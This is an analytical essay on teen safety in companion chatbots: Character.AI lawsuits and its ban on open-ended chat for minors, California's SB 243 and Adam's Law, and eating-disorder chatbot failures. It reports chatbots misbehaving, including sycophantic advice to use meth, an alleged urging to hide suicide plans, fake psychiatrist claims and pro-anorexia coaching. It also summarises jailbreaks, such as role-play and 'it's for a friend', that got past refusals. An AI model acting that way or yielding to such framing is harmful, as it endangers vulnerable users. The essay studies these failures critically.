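In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Eric Goldman calls the distinction between the app and its expression illusory, because nobody can discuss the defects without discussing what the app does. He also considers a developer's design choices a form of expression. This objection has some force when the remedy would change what characters write, but it is weaker against a parental alert, which would send a separate message and leave the chat unchanged.

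Gulf News' *Google, Character.AI agree to settle suits involving teen suicide* reported that the parties in Garcia's case told the court in January 2026 that they had reached a mediated settlement in principle of all claims. As a result, no jury will decide whether Character.AI should have told Garcia that her son was expressing suicidal thoughts. The defendants also settled four other cases, in New York, Colorado and Texas. They did not disclose the terms, and Character.AI declined to comment.

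States continued to sue. Kentucky's attorney general alleged that same month that the chatbots had "preyed on children and led them into self-harm", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. Pennsylvania sued in May over a character that allegedly claimed to be a psychiatrist licensed in the state and gave a fake licence number. A user who believed such a claim might also expect someone qualified to step in if she were in danger. Character.AI usually responds to complaints about its characters by pointing to its notice that they are fictional.

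### From a pop-up to reports for parents

Character.AI announced its first changes on 23 October 2024, in a post that also offered condolences to the Setzer family. When the system detected keywords related to suicide or self-harm, a pop-up would direct the user to the national suicide prevention line, according to TechRadar's *Character.AI institutes new safety measures for AI chatbot conversations*. The pop-up is a level 2 response.

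A keyword trigger costs little to run and is easy to explain, but it works poorly in role-play. It can interrupt a tragic scene that is no cause for concern, and it can miss a user who writes about death indirectly, with a phrase like "come home". Garcia says her son had also expressed suicidal thoughts more openly, so a pop-up might have reached him earlier.

In December 2024, the month of the Texas suit, the company introduced a separate model for teenagers. The model was meant to avoid certain responses and be less likely to produce sensitive or suggestive content, according to Axios' *Character.AI releases new safety features amid second lawsuit* (2024). The company also announced a notice after an hour on the app. These are mild level 3 responses, and they applied to every teenager, whether or not they showed signs of trouble.

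The tool for parents followed in March 2025. Axios' *Character.AI launches tool for "parental insights"* (2025) describes a weekly email that summarises a teenager's activity. Two versions of the company's own explanation, both from 2026, differ slightly. ConductAtlas, an independent archive of companies' terms, captured one in July, titled *Teen-Initiated Parental Insights Tool*. In that version, the email gives the time spent on the platform and the characters the teenager talks to most. In the other, a help page republished by k-ID, which supports account linking, parents see only screen time.

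The table sets the help page's version beside ChatGPT's parental controls.

| | ChatGPT | Character.AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who can propose the link | Parent or teenager | Teenager only |
| Can the parent limit use? | Yes, by setting hours when ChatGPT is unavailable | No |
| Does the parent see conversations? | No | No |
| Alert about a crisis | Yes, after human review, for signs of self-harm or disordered eating | None described |
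| Can the teenager end the link? | Yes, and the parent receives a notice | Yes, and the parent receives a notice |

A father might therefore learn from Character.AI's report that his daughter spent fifteen hours on the app last week, but not that she triggered the suicide pop-up every night. The hours could still usefully prompt him to ask her about it, though the report might look the same for a cheerful girl who enjoys fantasy stories.

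Character.AI's Community Guidelines, which ConductAtlas archived in May 2026, describe how automated tools and human reviewers deal with users who break the rules. In serious cases, the company may ban these users or report them to law enforcement. The guidelines do not provide for a reviewer to read a chat because the user may be suicidal, or for anyone to contact the user's family.

### The end of open-ended chat for minors

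On 29 October 2025 Character.AI announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat by 25 November. Until then they could chat for up to two hours a day, a limit that would fall over the following weeks. The company cited questions from regulators and what it called the "evolving landscape around AI and teens", according to MLex (2025). It also promised a new system for checking ages and funding for a non-profit AI Safety Lab.

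Minors could still make videos and stories with characters, and eMarketer's *Character AI cuts off chatbot access for minors amid safety push* reported that they could also reread their old chats. In terms of Nussbaum's list, the company tried to preserve some play and imagination while removing the imitation of a relationship.

To enforce an age limit, Character.AI only has to know how old someone is, whereas escalation on ChatGPT depends on finding a few users at risk among a very large number who are not. If Character.AI gets ages right, the ban covers suicidal role-play, encouragement of disordered eating, sexual conversations and dependence on a character. It also covers the withdrawal from family that Garcia alleges, which no keyword filter would catch.

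But the ban protects minors only from dangers that the chats create or make worse. A girl whose stepfather hits her was in as much danger after the ban as before it, and had one fewer place to mention it. A boy who was suicidal before he opened the app no longer sees the hotline pop-up in his chats, and he may turn to another chatbot with weaker safeguards. An isolated teenager may also have got comfort from a character, or practised saying things that she later said to a friend. The ban takes that away from every minor, including the majority who were probably in no danger.

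With an alert to parents, those users would have lost much less, but it would have missed every teenager without a linked parent and every crisis that the software failed to detect. Character.AI had no such system and its main attraction is the relationship with the chatbot, so stopping the chats was defensible. The case for doing the same on ChatGPT is weaker, because teenagers would lose homework help as well as companionship.

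Reactions to the announcement were mostly favourable but wary. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reports that Matthew Bergman, a lawyer for several of the families, said he had not seen another company take responsibility in this way in 30 years of litigation. Garcia called the age checks meaningless unless the company explained how they would work. If the system mistakes a fifteen-year-old for an adult, the teenager keeps the open-ended chats and loses the teenage safeguards.

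Meetali Jain, another lawyer for plaintiffs, pointed out that the features that foster dependence remained in place and affect adults too. The ban left adults' access to open-ended chat unchanged.

### Whether sudden withdrawal is itself a danger

Jodi Halpern, a bioethicist at the University of California, Berkeley, supported the ban but feared its immediate effects. She said in KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids* that children might feel as if a best friend or boyfriend had just died, and that at least some suicidal behaviour had followed the abrupt loss of a chatbot. She wanted parents to watch their children closely in the weeks after the cut-off and asked California's health department to issue a public warning.

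The company replied that it was taking care to introduce the ban slowly. Its spokesperson, Cassie Lawrence, said it had consulted experts in teenage online safety, reduced teenagers' daily hours before the cut-off, and given them lists of other forums and mental health resources. Lawrence said it had also announced the change widely so that teenagers would have time to adjust.

Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a non-profit that assesses technology for children, thought the time limits were better than stopping at once but wanted a more gradual reduction. He also wanted the company to connect distressed teenagers with clinicians and teach parents to recognise dependence.

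The evidence for Halpern's warning is thin. KQED cites the case of a 14-year-old in Florida who became despondent after his mother took his phone away as a punishment. She later interpreted his state as a mixture of withdrawal and grief. This is one mother's interpretation of one case, and losing a phone also cuts a boy off from his friends. Still, the danger is plausible, and guarding against it would have required few resources.

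The transition took 27 days. Character.AI already measured how long each teenager spent on the app, so it could have told linked parents that a child who chatted for hours every day was about to lose access. This would have disclosed nothing about the conversations. In its reply, the company listed notices to users through the app, its blog and forums such as Reddit, but did not mention writing to parents.

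The day before the cut-off, the California Department of Public Health issued *State Highlights Mental Health Resources for California Youth* (2025). The department acknowledged that some young people might experience "disruption or uncertainty", referred them to free counselling services and the 988 line, and said experts were still assessing the effects. The notice was milder than the warning Halpern wanted.

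### Bankruptcy and the users who remained

A year later, adults also faced losing access to the platform. Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. It was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, according to CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash*. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company told users it would wind the platform down if it found no suitable buyer, and linked to support resources.

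On 2 December the company announced that Smirks and Pangs, a new firm that planned to keep the platform running, had won the bidding. A Delaware court was due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December. Minors' accounts would not pass to the buyer, so teenagers would probably lose the old chats that the ban had let them keep.

On 20 November, before the auction, 42 attorneys general objected to the sale of users' data, including children's chats. Some users, including minors, had written about self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, sometimes to characters posing as therapists. The states argued that the proposed contract did not require the buyer to honour existing privacy commitments or deletion requests. At a minimum, they wanted children's chats and other sensitive data left out of any deal. The exclusion of minors' accounts partly meets that demand, but adults' chats would still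 pass to the buyer. Character.AI said that it was not selling data to a data buyer, and that the chats would move only so that users could keep their accounts.

The sale also included risk scores the company had given to users it flagged, according to IBTimes UK's *Bankrupt Character.AI Plans to Auction Off Children's Chats About Suicide and Self-Harm*. Those scores may measure rule-breaking rather than a user's own safety. If any tracked self-harm, the company already had part of what it would need for an alert.

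### Published rules on eating disorders and abuse

Character.AI's guidelines group eating disorders with suicide and self-harm. In the version ConductAtlas preserved, users should "be mindful" when discussing these subjects and must not promote, glorify or encourage them. The rule also covers extreme fitness content and body shaming that could promote eating disorders. Enforcement has fallen short, since Futurism found characters on the platform that promoted anorexia.

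The company describes the pop-up as a response to language about suicide or self-harm, so the grouping does not carry over to it. Someone who tells a character that she has stopped eating may therefore get no referral. The rule could even lead to penalties for her, because people who encourage an eating disorder in others may have one themselves. The penalties in the guidelines include removing content and suspending accounts.

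On abuse, the company bans grooming, sexual extortion, child abuse imagery, harassment and bullying. These rules all target the person who does the harm, for whom the threat of a police report makes sense. A user who writes that her father hits her has broken no rule, and the guidelines don't describe how to respond to her.

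## California's companion-chatbot law and the threats it names

On 13 October 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 243, by State Senator Steve Padilla, which made a version of Character.AI's suicide pop-up compulsory in California. Sixteen days later, Character.AI announced that minors would lose open-ended chat. The law took effect on 1 January 2026 and requires companies to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. It doesn't mention eating disorders or violence at home, and it doesn't require companies to tell anyone else that a user is in danger.

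### Which companies and chatbots it covers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines an operator as a person, including a company, who makes a companion-chatbot platform available to a user in California. The definition sets no minimum size and applies wherever the company is based.

A companion chatbot is an AI system that gives adaptive, human-like responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs". The definition mentions human-like features and the ability to sustain a relationship across several interactions. Because it depends on what the system can do, a company can't avoid the law by marketing its chatbot as a homework helper. There are three exclusions:

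- bots that serve only for customer service, a business's operations, productivity and analysis of source material, internal research or technical assistance;
- video-game bots that can reply only about the game and cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct;
- stand-alone voice assistants, such as smart speakers, that do not sustain a relationship or produce replies likely to stir a user's emotions.

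Whether ChatGPT falls under the law depends partly on the word "only" in the first exclusion. The California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading* (2025) quotes a complaint from the trade association TechNet that the definition still covered general-purpose models. TechNet asked whether a mock job interview meets a user's social needs, and whether a model that can draw on earlier questions is sustaining a relationship. The final text doesn't settle either point. But ChatGPT has a memory feature and some people use it for company, so the definition probably covers it. Legislators seem to have thought so by 2026, when they reused the definition in a law named after Adam Raine, who had used ChatGPT.

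### The duty to refer suicidal users

Operators may not let a companion chatbot engage with users unless they maintain a protocol for preventing it from producing "suicidal ideation, suicide, or self-harm content". If a user expresses suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm, the operator must show a notice referring the user to a crisis service, such as a hotline or text line. Operators must also publish details of the protocol on their websites.

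These duties correspond to levels 1 and 2, and they apply to adults as well as minors. The notice is due even if the user hasn't described a plan and isn't in immediate danger. The text makes no exception for fiction, so a role-play company can't safely assume that a character's despair is only fictional.

The protocol's wording could also make chatbots worse at talking to suicidal people. Earlier analyses described a protocol for "addressing" users' suicidal thoughts. The signed text is about preventing suicide-related content, and the annual report must describe the operator's protocols to "prohibit a companion chatbot response about suicidal ideation". A cautious company might therefore have its chatbot refuse to discuss suicide and give a phone number instead. OpenAI's Model Spec lists a very similar reply as a violation because it offers the number without sympathy. A court could well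 read the law as covering only harmful content, but the text doesn't limit it that way.

### Disclosure and known minors

If a chatbot would mislead a reasonable person into thinking it was human, the operator must clearly disclose that it isn't. Every operator must also warn users that companion chatbots may not suit some minors.

The law adds three duties when the operator knows that a user is a minor. The operator must disclose that the user is talking to an AI. During a continuing conversation, it must remind the user at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human. It must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or directly telling the minor to engage in sexually explicit conduct. This last duty doesn't cover sexual role-play in text that never tells the minor to do anything.

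The reminders resemble the hourly notice that Character.AI introduced in 2024, and on the six-level scale they are at most a mild form of level 3. Every known minor gets the same reminders, whatever they write and whether or not they are in danger.

All three duties depend on what the company knows about a user's age. The Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, objected that operators can easily ignore an actual-knowledge requirement. A company that never asks users their age has less to comply with than one that asks.

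### Annual reports and private lawsuits

From 1 July 2027, each operator must report annually to the Office of Suicide Prevention, part of California's public health department. The operator must state how many crisis referrals it issued in the preceding calendar year, so the first reports should cover 2026, and describe its protocols for detecting and responding to suicidal ideation. The reports may not contain information about individual users, and the office will publish data from them.

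The number of referrals will be hard to interpret. It could be low because few users were suicidal or because the company's software missed most of those who were. A few people in long crises could also make it high, because companies must count notices rather than users. OpenAI says ChatGPT directed one user, Adam Raine, to seek help more than 100 times.

Operators must also use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation". The law doesn't define these methods or require operators to report the resulting measurements. A company could estimate what share of its users show signs of suicidal planning, as OpenAI did in October 2025, without having to disclose the result.

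Anyone injured because an operator broke the law can sue. A successful plaintiff can obtain a court order, legal costs and either actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. TechNet argued that this exposed companies to liability for trivial faults, such as a glitch that delays a three-hour reminder. The injury requirement limits that risk. The $1,000 minimum matters most when an injury is hard to value in money, and would make little difference after a death. Families can still bring claims like those the Raines brought, because the law leaves other duties and remedies in place.

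### One user, three disclosures

Suppose a fifteen-year-old tells a companion chatbot on Monday that she has been thinking about killing herself. On Tuesday she says she has been starving herself to lose weight, and on Wednesday she says her father hit her.

After Monday's message, the law requires the company to show her a notice referring her to a crisis service and to include that notice in its annual count. It doesn't require the company to have an employee read the message, tell her mother or find out whether she called the service. If she writes the same thing every night for three months, the company must show her the same notice each time.

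Tuesday's message triggers no duty under the most natural reading of the law. Her lawyer could argue that starvation is self-harm, a term the law doesn't define. But when the legislature wrote a second chatbot law in 2026, it listed disordered eating separately from self-harm, which suggests it didn't think self-harm included disordered eating. A message saying she hoped the diet would kill her would trigger the duty, because it would express suicidal ideation.

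SB 243 doesn't require the company to act on Wednesday's message either, though other laws require certain professionals to report child abuse. The company may offer her a helpline on Tuesday and Wednesday, but it would also comply with SB 243 if its chatbot changed the subject.

All three messages describe threats to the basic functions a person needs to survive. SB 243 therefore distinguishes between survival threats that come from a suicidal or self-injuring user and those that come from an illness or another person.

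### How the bill shrank

Legislators had heard about more kinds of harm than the final text of SB 243 covers. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2025) describes the 17-year-old with autism in the Texas suit against Character.AI. His family alleges that within six months of using the service he began cutting himself, lost 20 pounds and withdrew from his relatives. Character.AI has responded to such suits by saying it takes safety seriously. If he had told a chatbot about all three changes, SB 243 would have required a referral only for the cutting.

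Three months later, members of the Assembly worried most about sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to please its user. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2025) cites an experiment with an invented user, a taxi driver who was trying to give up methamphetamine but feared losing his job. The chatbot told him to take a small dose to get through the week. The committee also cites an MIT Media Lab finding that about 12% of users turned to companion chatbots because they were lonely. The signed law mentions neither addiction nor loneliness.

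The early drafts had a rule that could have helped with such problems. It would have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging people to use them more. The table compares two of the drafts with the final law, using the Senate committee's analysis of the March draft and the July edition of the California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading* (2025).

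| | March 2025 draft | July 2025 draft | Signed law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encouraging heavier use | Reasonable steps to prevent it | Reasonable steps to prevent it | No rule |
| Reminders that the chatbot isn't human | All users, at the start and every three hours | All users, at the start and every three hours | Every three hours for known minors; others only if a reasonable person would be misled |
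| Annual figures | Cases of suicidal ideation detected; times the chatbot raised the subject | The same two figures | Crisis referrals issued |
| Outside audits | Regular third-party audits | Regular independent audits, with a public summary | None |

Most of the cuts came in amendments of 4 September 2025. The change from counting detected cases to counting referrals is a smaller loss than it first appears, because both figures leave out suicidal users whom the software misses. Reporting both would have been more useful, since a gap between them would have shown how often a company detected a problem but made no referral.

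The other deleted figure, the number of times a chatbot raised suicide with a user, is harder to replace. It would have given the state some information about the product's own behaviour. The July draft also provided for independent auditors, who might have tested whether a company was missing cases, but under the final law the company describes its own protocol and reports its own number.

The Tech Oversight Project withdrew its support over the September amendments. It objected to the weaker protections, the exemptions for video games and smart speakers, the loss of audits and the wait until 2027 for reports, and it warned that the bill would give parents a false sense of protection. It did not object that the bill left out eating disorders and abuse.

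### The vetoed bill and New York's law

Hours after signing SB 243, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, Assembly Bill 1064 by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. The first draft of AB 1064 would have created a board to rank AI products for children by risk, and it put companion chatbots likely to cause a child to form a lasting emotional attachment in the prohibited category. This version would have protected children's relationships even when no one's life was at risk.

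By the time the bill reached Newsom, it would have barred companies from offering companion chatbots to anyone under 18 unless they could ensure that the chatbots would not hold sexual conversations or encourage self-harm, according to Education Week's *New California Laws Aim to Protect Kids From Social Media* (2026). The final bill also listed disordered eating among the things a chatbot must not encourage. Newsom wrote in his veto message that restrictions this broad might unintentionally stop minors from using such products at all.

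His objection has some merit, because a company can make harmful replies rare but would struggle to prove that a language model could never produce one. The bill's ban on encouraging disordered eating also wouldn't have required a chatbot to offer help to a girl who already has an eating disorder.

New York's companion law, in force since 5 November 2025, covers much the same dangers as SB 243. Operators must have a protocol for detecting and addressing suicidal ideation or self-harm, including referral to a crisis service. They must also remind users of all ages that they are not talking to a human, at the start and every three hours, as early drafts of California's bill would have required. The state attorney general enforces the law and can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day. The law doesn't mention eating disorders or abuse by others, and it doesn't require operators to alert a relative.

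### Adam's Law

California returned to the subject in 2026 with Senate Bill 1119, which Padilla wrote with Bauer-Kahan and Assemblymember Buffy Wicks. Lawmakers called it Adam's Law, after Adam Raine, and Newsom signed it on 10 September. Raine's mother, Maria, brought his photograph to the signing, and OpenAI publicly supported the bill that day, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026). The state Senate passed SB 1119 by 39 votes to 0 (LegiScan, *CA SB1119*, 2026), compared with 28 to 5 at its first floor vote on SB 243.

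The new law keeps SB 243's protocol and referral for users of all ages. It replaces the rules for known minors with a much longer set, which GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces in full. Operators must determine users' ages by specified methods or give everyone the protections meant for children, so they can no longer avoid the rules for minors by not knowing users' ages.

For the first time, California also addresses escalation. If an operator determines that there is a credible and imminent threat that a child will attempt suicide or self-harm, it must do at least one of two things:

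1. Notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's, as soon as practicable, unless the notice risks a threat of serious harm to the child. It must also tell the child that it is doing so.
2. Give the child a quick way to connect directly to 988 or an equivalent helpline.

The second option is still a level 2 response, although news reports describe this clause as a duty to notify parents in certain cases. A company can comply without alerting anyone, even when the accounts are linked, and it does not have to use human reviewers to decide whether a threat is credible.

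Operators have a firmer duty to tell parents after harm has occurred. If an operator knows that a child has died or seriously harmed themselves "based on" conversations with the chatbot, it must notify a parent where practicable. It must also keep the relevant conversations for at least three years.

ChatGPT's parental alerts already resemble the first option. OpenAI may still have to change them, since it doesn't describe warning the teenager before it contacts a parent. For teenagers without linked accounts, it would need to provide the direct connection to a helpline.

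Other provisions protect broader functionings. Operators must take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from expressing romantic interest in a child, encouraging her to rely on it for emotional support, claiming a special understanding of her or flattering her excessively. By default, a child can chat for no more than an hour at a time and two hours a day, and the chatbot can't carry memories from one conversation to the next. Only a parent can change these settings. The memory rule has an exception for information needed to keep the child safe, which seems to permit OpenAI's safety summaries. The time limits are level 3 measures that apply to every child, like Character.AI's two-hour limit in the weeks before its ban.

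Eating disorders and abuse appear in the text, but with weaker duties attached. The table applies both laws to the fifteen-year-old's messages.

| What she discloses | SB 243 | Adam's Law |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal thoughts | Referral to a crisis service | The same referral. If the threat is credible and imminent, notice to a linked parent or a direct connection to a helpline |
| Starvation dieting | No duty | Reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from encouraging disordered eating |
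| Violence at home | No duty | The chatbot may give suitable information about abuse, but doesn't have to |

In the second and third cases, the operator must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from discouraging her from telling a professional or an appropriate adult. This rule would cover conduct like that alleged in the Raine case, where the parents say ChatGPT urged their son to hide his plans. The rule does not require the chatbot to suggest that she tell someone.

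Companies must also assess the risk of "covered harms" before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, and reasonably mitigate any risks to children they find. The term includes foreseeable physical harm and severe psychological harm caused by a child's use of a chatbot. It could cover a chatbot that worsens a girl's eating disorder, but not violence by her father, which the chatbot did not cause. The crisis protocol for an individual child, however, covers only suicide and self-harm.

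Outside audits also return, with the first due by 1 January 2029, or before a chatbot's public release if that is later, and then every two years. Companies with annual revenue under $500 million, probably including most that sell only companion chatbots, are exempt until 2032. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. Children who suffer actual harm, or their parents, can sue for breaches of the main safeguards, but without SB 243's $1,000 minimum.

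The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but most of its requirements become operative only on 1 July, according to the National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements*. SB 243's rules for known minors appear to lapse on 1 January. Read literally, the two laws would require neither break reminders nor limits on sexual content for minors during those six months. The duty to refer suicidal users to crisis services continues throughout.

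Newsom signed more than ten other child-safety bills on the same day. One of them, SB 867, imposes a four-year ban on toys with built-in chatbots for children under 16, according to Mondaq's *California Signs Nation-Leading AI Chatbot And Social Media Laws*.

Another 2026 proposal, a bill described by the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026), would have required a chatbot to pause after two "credible crisis expressions" within 72 hours and direct the user to 988. A pause is a level 3 response, and it would conflict with OpenAI's rule that the assistant should never quit a conversation about mental health. It might prevent the kind of spiral that the Raines describe, but it could also cut off a user just after she had said twice that she was in danger.

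### Whether the list should be longer

The case for a short list of threats is partly constitutional. A law that regulates speech because of its content must serve a compelling purpose by the least restrictive means. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told the Senate committee that preventing suicide was probably such a purpose, but it opposed SB 243's protocol requirement as too vague for a company to know how to comply. Adding eating disorders and abuse would require the state to defend each addition and extend a duty that the group already thought unclear.

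This objection is stronger against limits on what a chatbot may discuss than against a referral. A notice with a phone number removes nothing from the conversation, and a legislature could specify the notice's contents precisely.

Industry groups mainly objected to cost and legal exposure. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, by 2026 a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce was calling SB 1119 overly prescriptive, and the American Innovators Network said it would burden start-ups disproportionately. With a longer list of threats, companies would have to build more classifiers and could be sued over more missed cases. Messages about food and family arguments are very common, so a loosely worded duty would produce many pointless notices. Limiting the duty to clear disclosures, such as a child writing that her father hit her, would prevent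 many of these.

The Children's Advocacy Institute at the University of San Diego argued that a parallel bill, AB 2023, did not go far enough to protect children. In *A Victory for Children*, Padilla's office described Adam's Law as the most comprehensive digital protections in the United States for children who use chatbots. The legislature added disordered eating within a year of passing SB 243, but it has still not required chatbots to refer anyone to help for an eating disorder or abuse.

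That omission is hard to justify at level 2, where the company already has to detect one kind of crisis and show a notice. Alerts are harder to extend to other threats. A parent may be the right person to hear about an eating disorder, but a girl who reports violence at home could be in more danger if the company writes to her father. When a child is suicidal, Adam's Law already drops the notice to a parent if it could expose the child to serious harm.

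## Eating disorders: content rules first, alerts to parents in 2026

Anorexia kills people, but OpenAI's alerts to parents did not cover it until August 2026, and California still does not require chatbots to refer users to help for it. This is hard to reconcile with the view that chatbot companies simply put survival first.

*Systematic Review and Meta‐Analysis of Mortality in Patients With Anorexia Nervosa* (Lai, Lai and colleagues, 2025) pooled data on about 30,000 patients and found that people with anorexia died at 5.06 times the rate expected for their age and sex (95% confidence interval 3.47 to 7.38). Results varied widely between studies, and most studies recruited from specialist clinics, whose patients are probably sicker than average. Four studies that sampled the wider population gave a ratio of 2.60, although the difference could be due to chance. *Mortality and hospital admissions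 in people with eating disorders*, an English study of medical records, found that the death rate for anorexia was 3.49 times that of a comparison group, with no clear increase for bulimia.

Young people rarely die, so even at five times the expected death rate, the risk in any given week is small. An earlier meta-analysis cited by Lai and colleagues estimated about five deaths per 1,000 patients a year. A company that waits for signs of imminent death will therefore see none in most conversations, including many with people who later die of the illness. Suicide accounted for 21% of the deaths in the pooled studies, so an alert that covers only suicide and self-harm would miss the danger in most fatal cases. Heart conditions accounted for another 19%, though that figure is based on only 77 deaths.

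Many people with anorexia also do not want help, or want it only some of the time, because they value being thin. In *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders*, Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues (2022) report that one user, asked when she had felt best about her body, said it was when she was underweight. The same paper reports that fewer than 20% of people with eating disorders ever receive treatment. Reluctance is presumably only part of the reason, since treatment is also expensive and scarce.

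### Tessa

Chan and colleagues designed Tessa, a chatbot to prevent eating disorders in at-risk women aged 18 to 30. It led each user through an introduction and eight conversations on subjects such as the ideal of thinness and critical comments about people's bodies, using replies the researchers had written in advance. For their trial, they turned away women who already seemed to have an eating disorder and told them how to reach a helpline run by the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American non-profit. The programme reduced users' worries about weight and shape, according to *Using Chatbot Technology to Improve Brazilian Adolescents’ Body Image and Mental Health*.

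Even Tessa's scripted replies went wrong at first, because they tended to praise whatever a user wrote. When one woman said that she hated her appearance and had no friends, Tessa told her to keep recognising her great qualities. Over six months the researchers reviewed up to 52,129 comments from 2,409 users and replaced most of the automatic praise with neutral wording. This took them 60 hours at most, or about a minute and a half per user. They read the transcripts only once a month, which might be soon enough for a danger that builds over months but would be far too slow for a suicidal user.

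In March 2023 NEDA told its helpline volunteers that it would close the service and move towards the chatbot Tessa. Nearly 70,000 people had used the helpline the year before, according to WHYY's *National Eating Disorders Association phases out human helpline, pivots to chatbot*. NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, later said that the two decisions were separate, and that NEDA had not meant to suggest Tessa could offer the same human connection.

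Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had struggled with an eating disorder since childhood, tried the chatbot, Tessa, that May. Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) reports that she asked how it supported people with eating disorders. Tessa suggested resources on healthy eating and soon gave her weight-loss tips, including calorie targets. NEDA disabled the chatbot on 30 May, less than 24 hours after Maxwell sent in screenshots.

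NEDA and Cass, the company that operated Tessa, blamed each other. In 2022, Cass had added a feature that let Tessa generate new answers instead of choosing from the script. Michiel Rauws, who ran Cass, said the change was part of NEDA's contract. Thompson said nobody had told NEDA about it and NEDA would have refused.

The upgrade cannot be the whole explanation if Rauws is right about an earlier complaint. In October 2022, the head of another eating disorders charity reported that Tessa was dividing snacks into healthy and unhealthy ones. Rauws said this text came from the script, but Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, who helped lead the design team, denied that her team had written it. Whoever wrote it, NEDA had seven months' warning that Tessa could give diet advice.

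*Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* argues that Tessa was never truly rule-based, because it used AI to judge the tone of users' comments. The paper cites Tessa's reply about great qualities as evidence. But Chan and colleagues attribute that reply to a standard script and list tone detection among the remedies. The generative feature is a much better explanation for what Maxwell saw.

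Tessa's audience had also changed, because the trial had excluded people with eating disorders and NEDA was promoting the chatbot to them. Maxwell observed that the advice she received might sound harmless to most listeners. The same sentence about calories can be ordinary advice for one reader and dangerous for another, so a chatbot needs to know something about the user to apply a general rule against "harmful content".

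### The Center for Countering Digital Hate's tests

General-purpose chatbots had problems with more obvious requests. In June 2023 researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaigning non-profit, gave the same 20 prompts to ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Snapchat's My AI. The center's report, *AI and Eating Disorders* (2023), explains that the prompts drew on research and on eating disorder forums. Most asked openly for extreme diets or other dangerous ways to lose weight.

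The researchers then repeated the prompts with "jailbreaks", wording that gets a chatbot to ignore its safety rules, usually by giving it a character to play.

| Chatbot | Harmful answers, plain prompts | Harmful answers, with jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 4 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Bard | 10 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| My AI | 0 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| All three | 14 of 60 (23%) | 40 of 60 (67%) |

The group's headline figure of 41% combines both columns with a separate test of image generators, so the 23% is a better guide to what someone would have got by simply asking.

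Warnings or advice to see a professional accompanied 94% of the harmful answers. On the six-level scale, the chatbots failed at level 1 but carried out a version of level 2. That combination may protect a curious user who had not realised that a diet was dangerous, but it probably does little for someone who knows the danger and wants the diet anyway. My AI did better on the plain prompts, refusing every one and encouraging the user to seek medical help.

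The test was small, and the report does not explain how the researchers judged answers harmful. Even if the 20 prompts were a random sample of such requests, ChatGPT's four failures would be compatible with a true failure rate from about 6% to 44%. Bard gave fewer harmful answers with jailbreaks than without, which suggests that chance had a sizeable effect on the results. Each prompt was a single question, so the test could not show how a chatbot would treat someone whose illness became apparent over weeks.

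Some people did, however, use chatbots much as the test assumed. On an eating disorder forum with more than 500,000 users, the researchers found members sharing AI-generated diet plans and images of very thin bodies. These members were using chatbots to pursue the illness, and a message offering help would have been unsolicited.

The group returned to ChatGPT two years later, this time posing as three 13-year-olds. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Is ChatGPT a real or fake friend?* (2025) reports that the chatbot gave them dangerous advice within minutes. One of the invented teenagers had an eating disorder, while the other two asked about self-harm and drugs. The researchers had 20 prepared prompts for each and talked to ChatGPT for up to two hours. They could easily get round its refusals by saying the information was for a friend or a presentation, according to CommBox's *Fake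 friend*, a summary of the study.

The researchers also sent each of the 60 prompts 20 times through the API, the interface for software developers, according to Altiorem's *Fake friend*. They classed 638 of the 1,200 answers (53%) as harmful. The Associated Press reviewed more than three hours of the conversations, PBS's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide* (2025) reported. It found that ChatGPT typically warned the user before giving a detailed plan, which is the same pattern as in 2023.

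The 53% covers all three subjects, so it is not a failure rate for eating disorders. It also doesn't show that ChatGPT had got worse since 2023, because the prompts were different. The 1,200 answers came from 60 questions, all chosen to probe for failures. Requests sent through the API don't come from a teenager's account, so they may not trigger the same safeguards as requests made in the app.

The excuse about a friend is more informative than the percentage. Some people who say they are asking for a friend really are, and ChatGPT can't tell who is lying. But a worried friend needs to know how to recognise an eating disorder and what to say about it, and doesn't need a starvation diet. A chatbot could therefore believe the excuse and still refuse to provide the diet.

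### Pro-anorexia characters on Character.AI

Neither test included Character.AI, where Futurism found characters that promoted anorexia. This failure differs from ChatGPT's because Character.AI invites users to invent and publish personalities, so one person's pro-anorexia coach is available to everyone else. A ChatGPT user who wanted an enthusiastic diet coach had to talk the model into playing one, which is roughly what a jailbreak does.

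A chatbot character can also praise a user for eating less and greet her again the next day, which would make her feel that she had company in the illness. Friendship is one of the broader functionings and probably helps many patients recover, but this imitation of it would harm her health.

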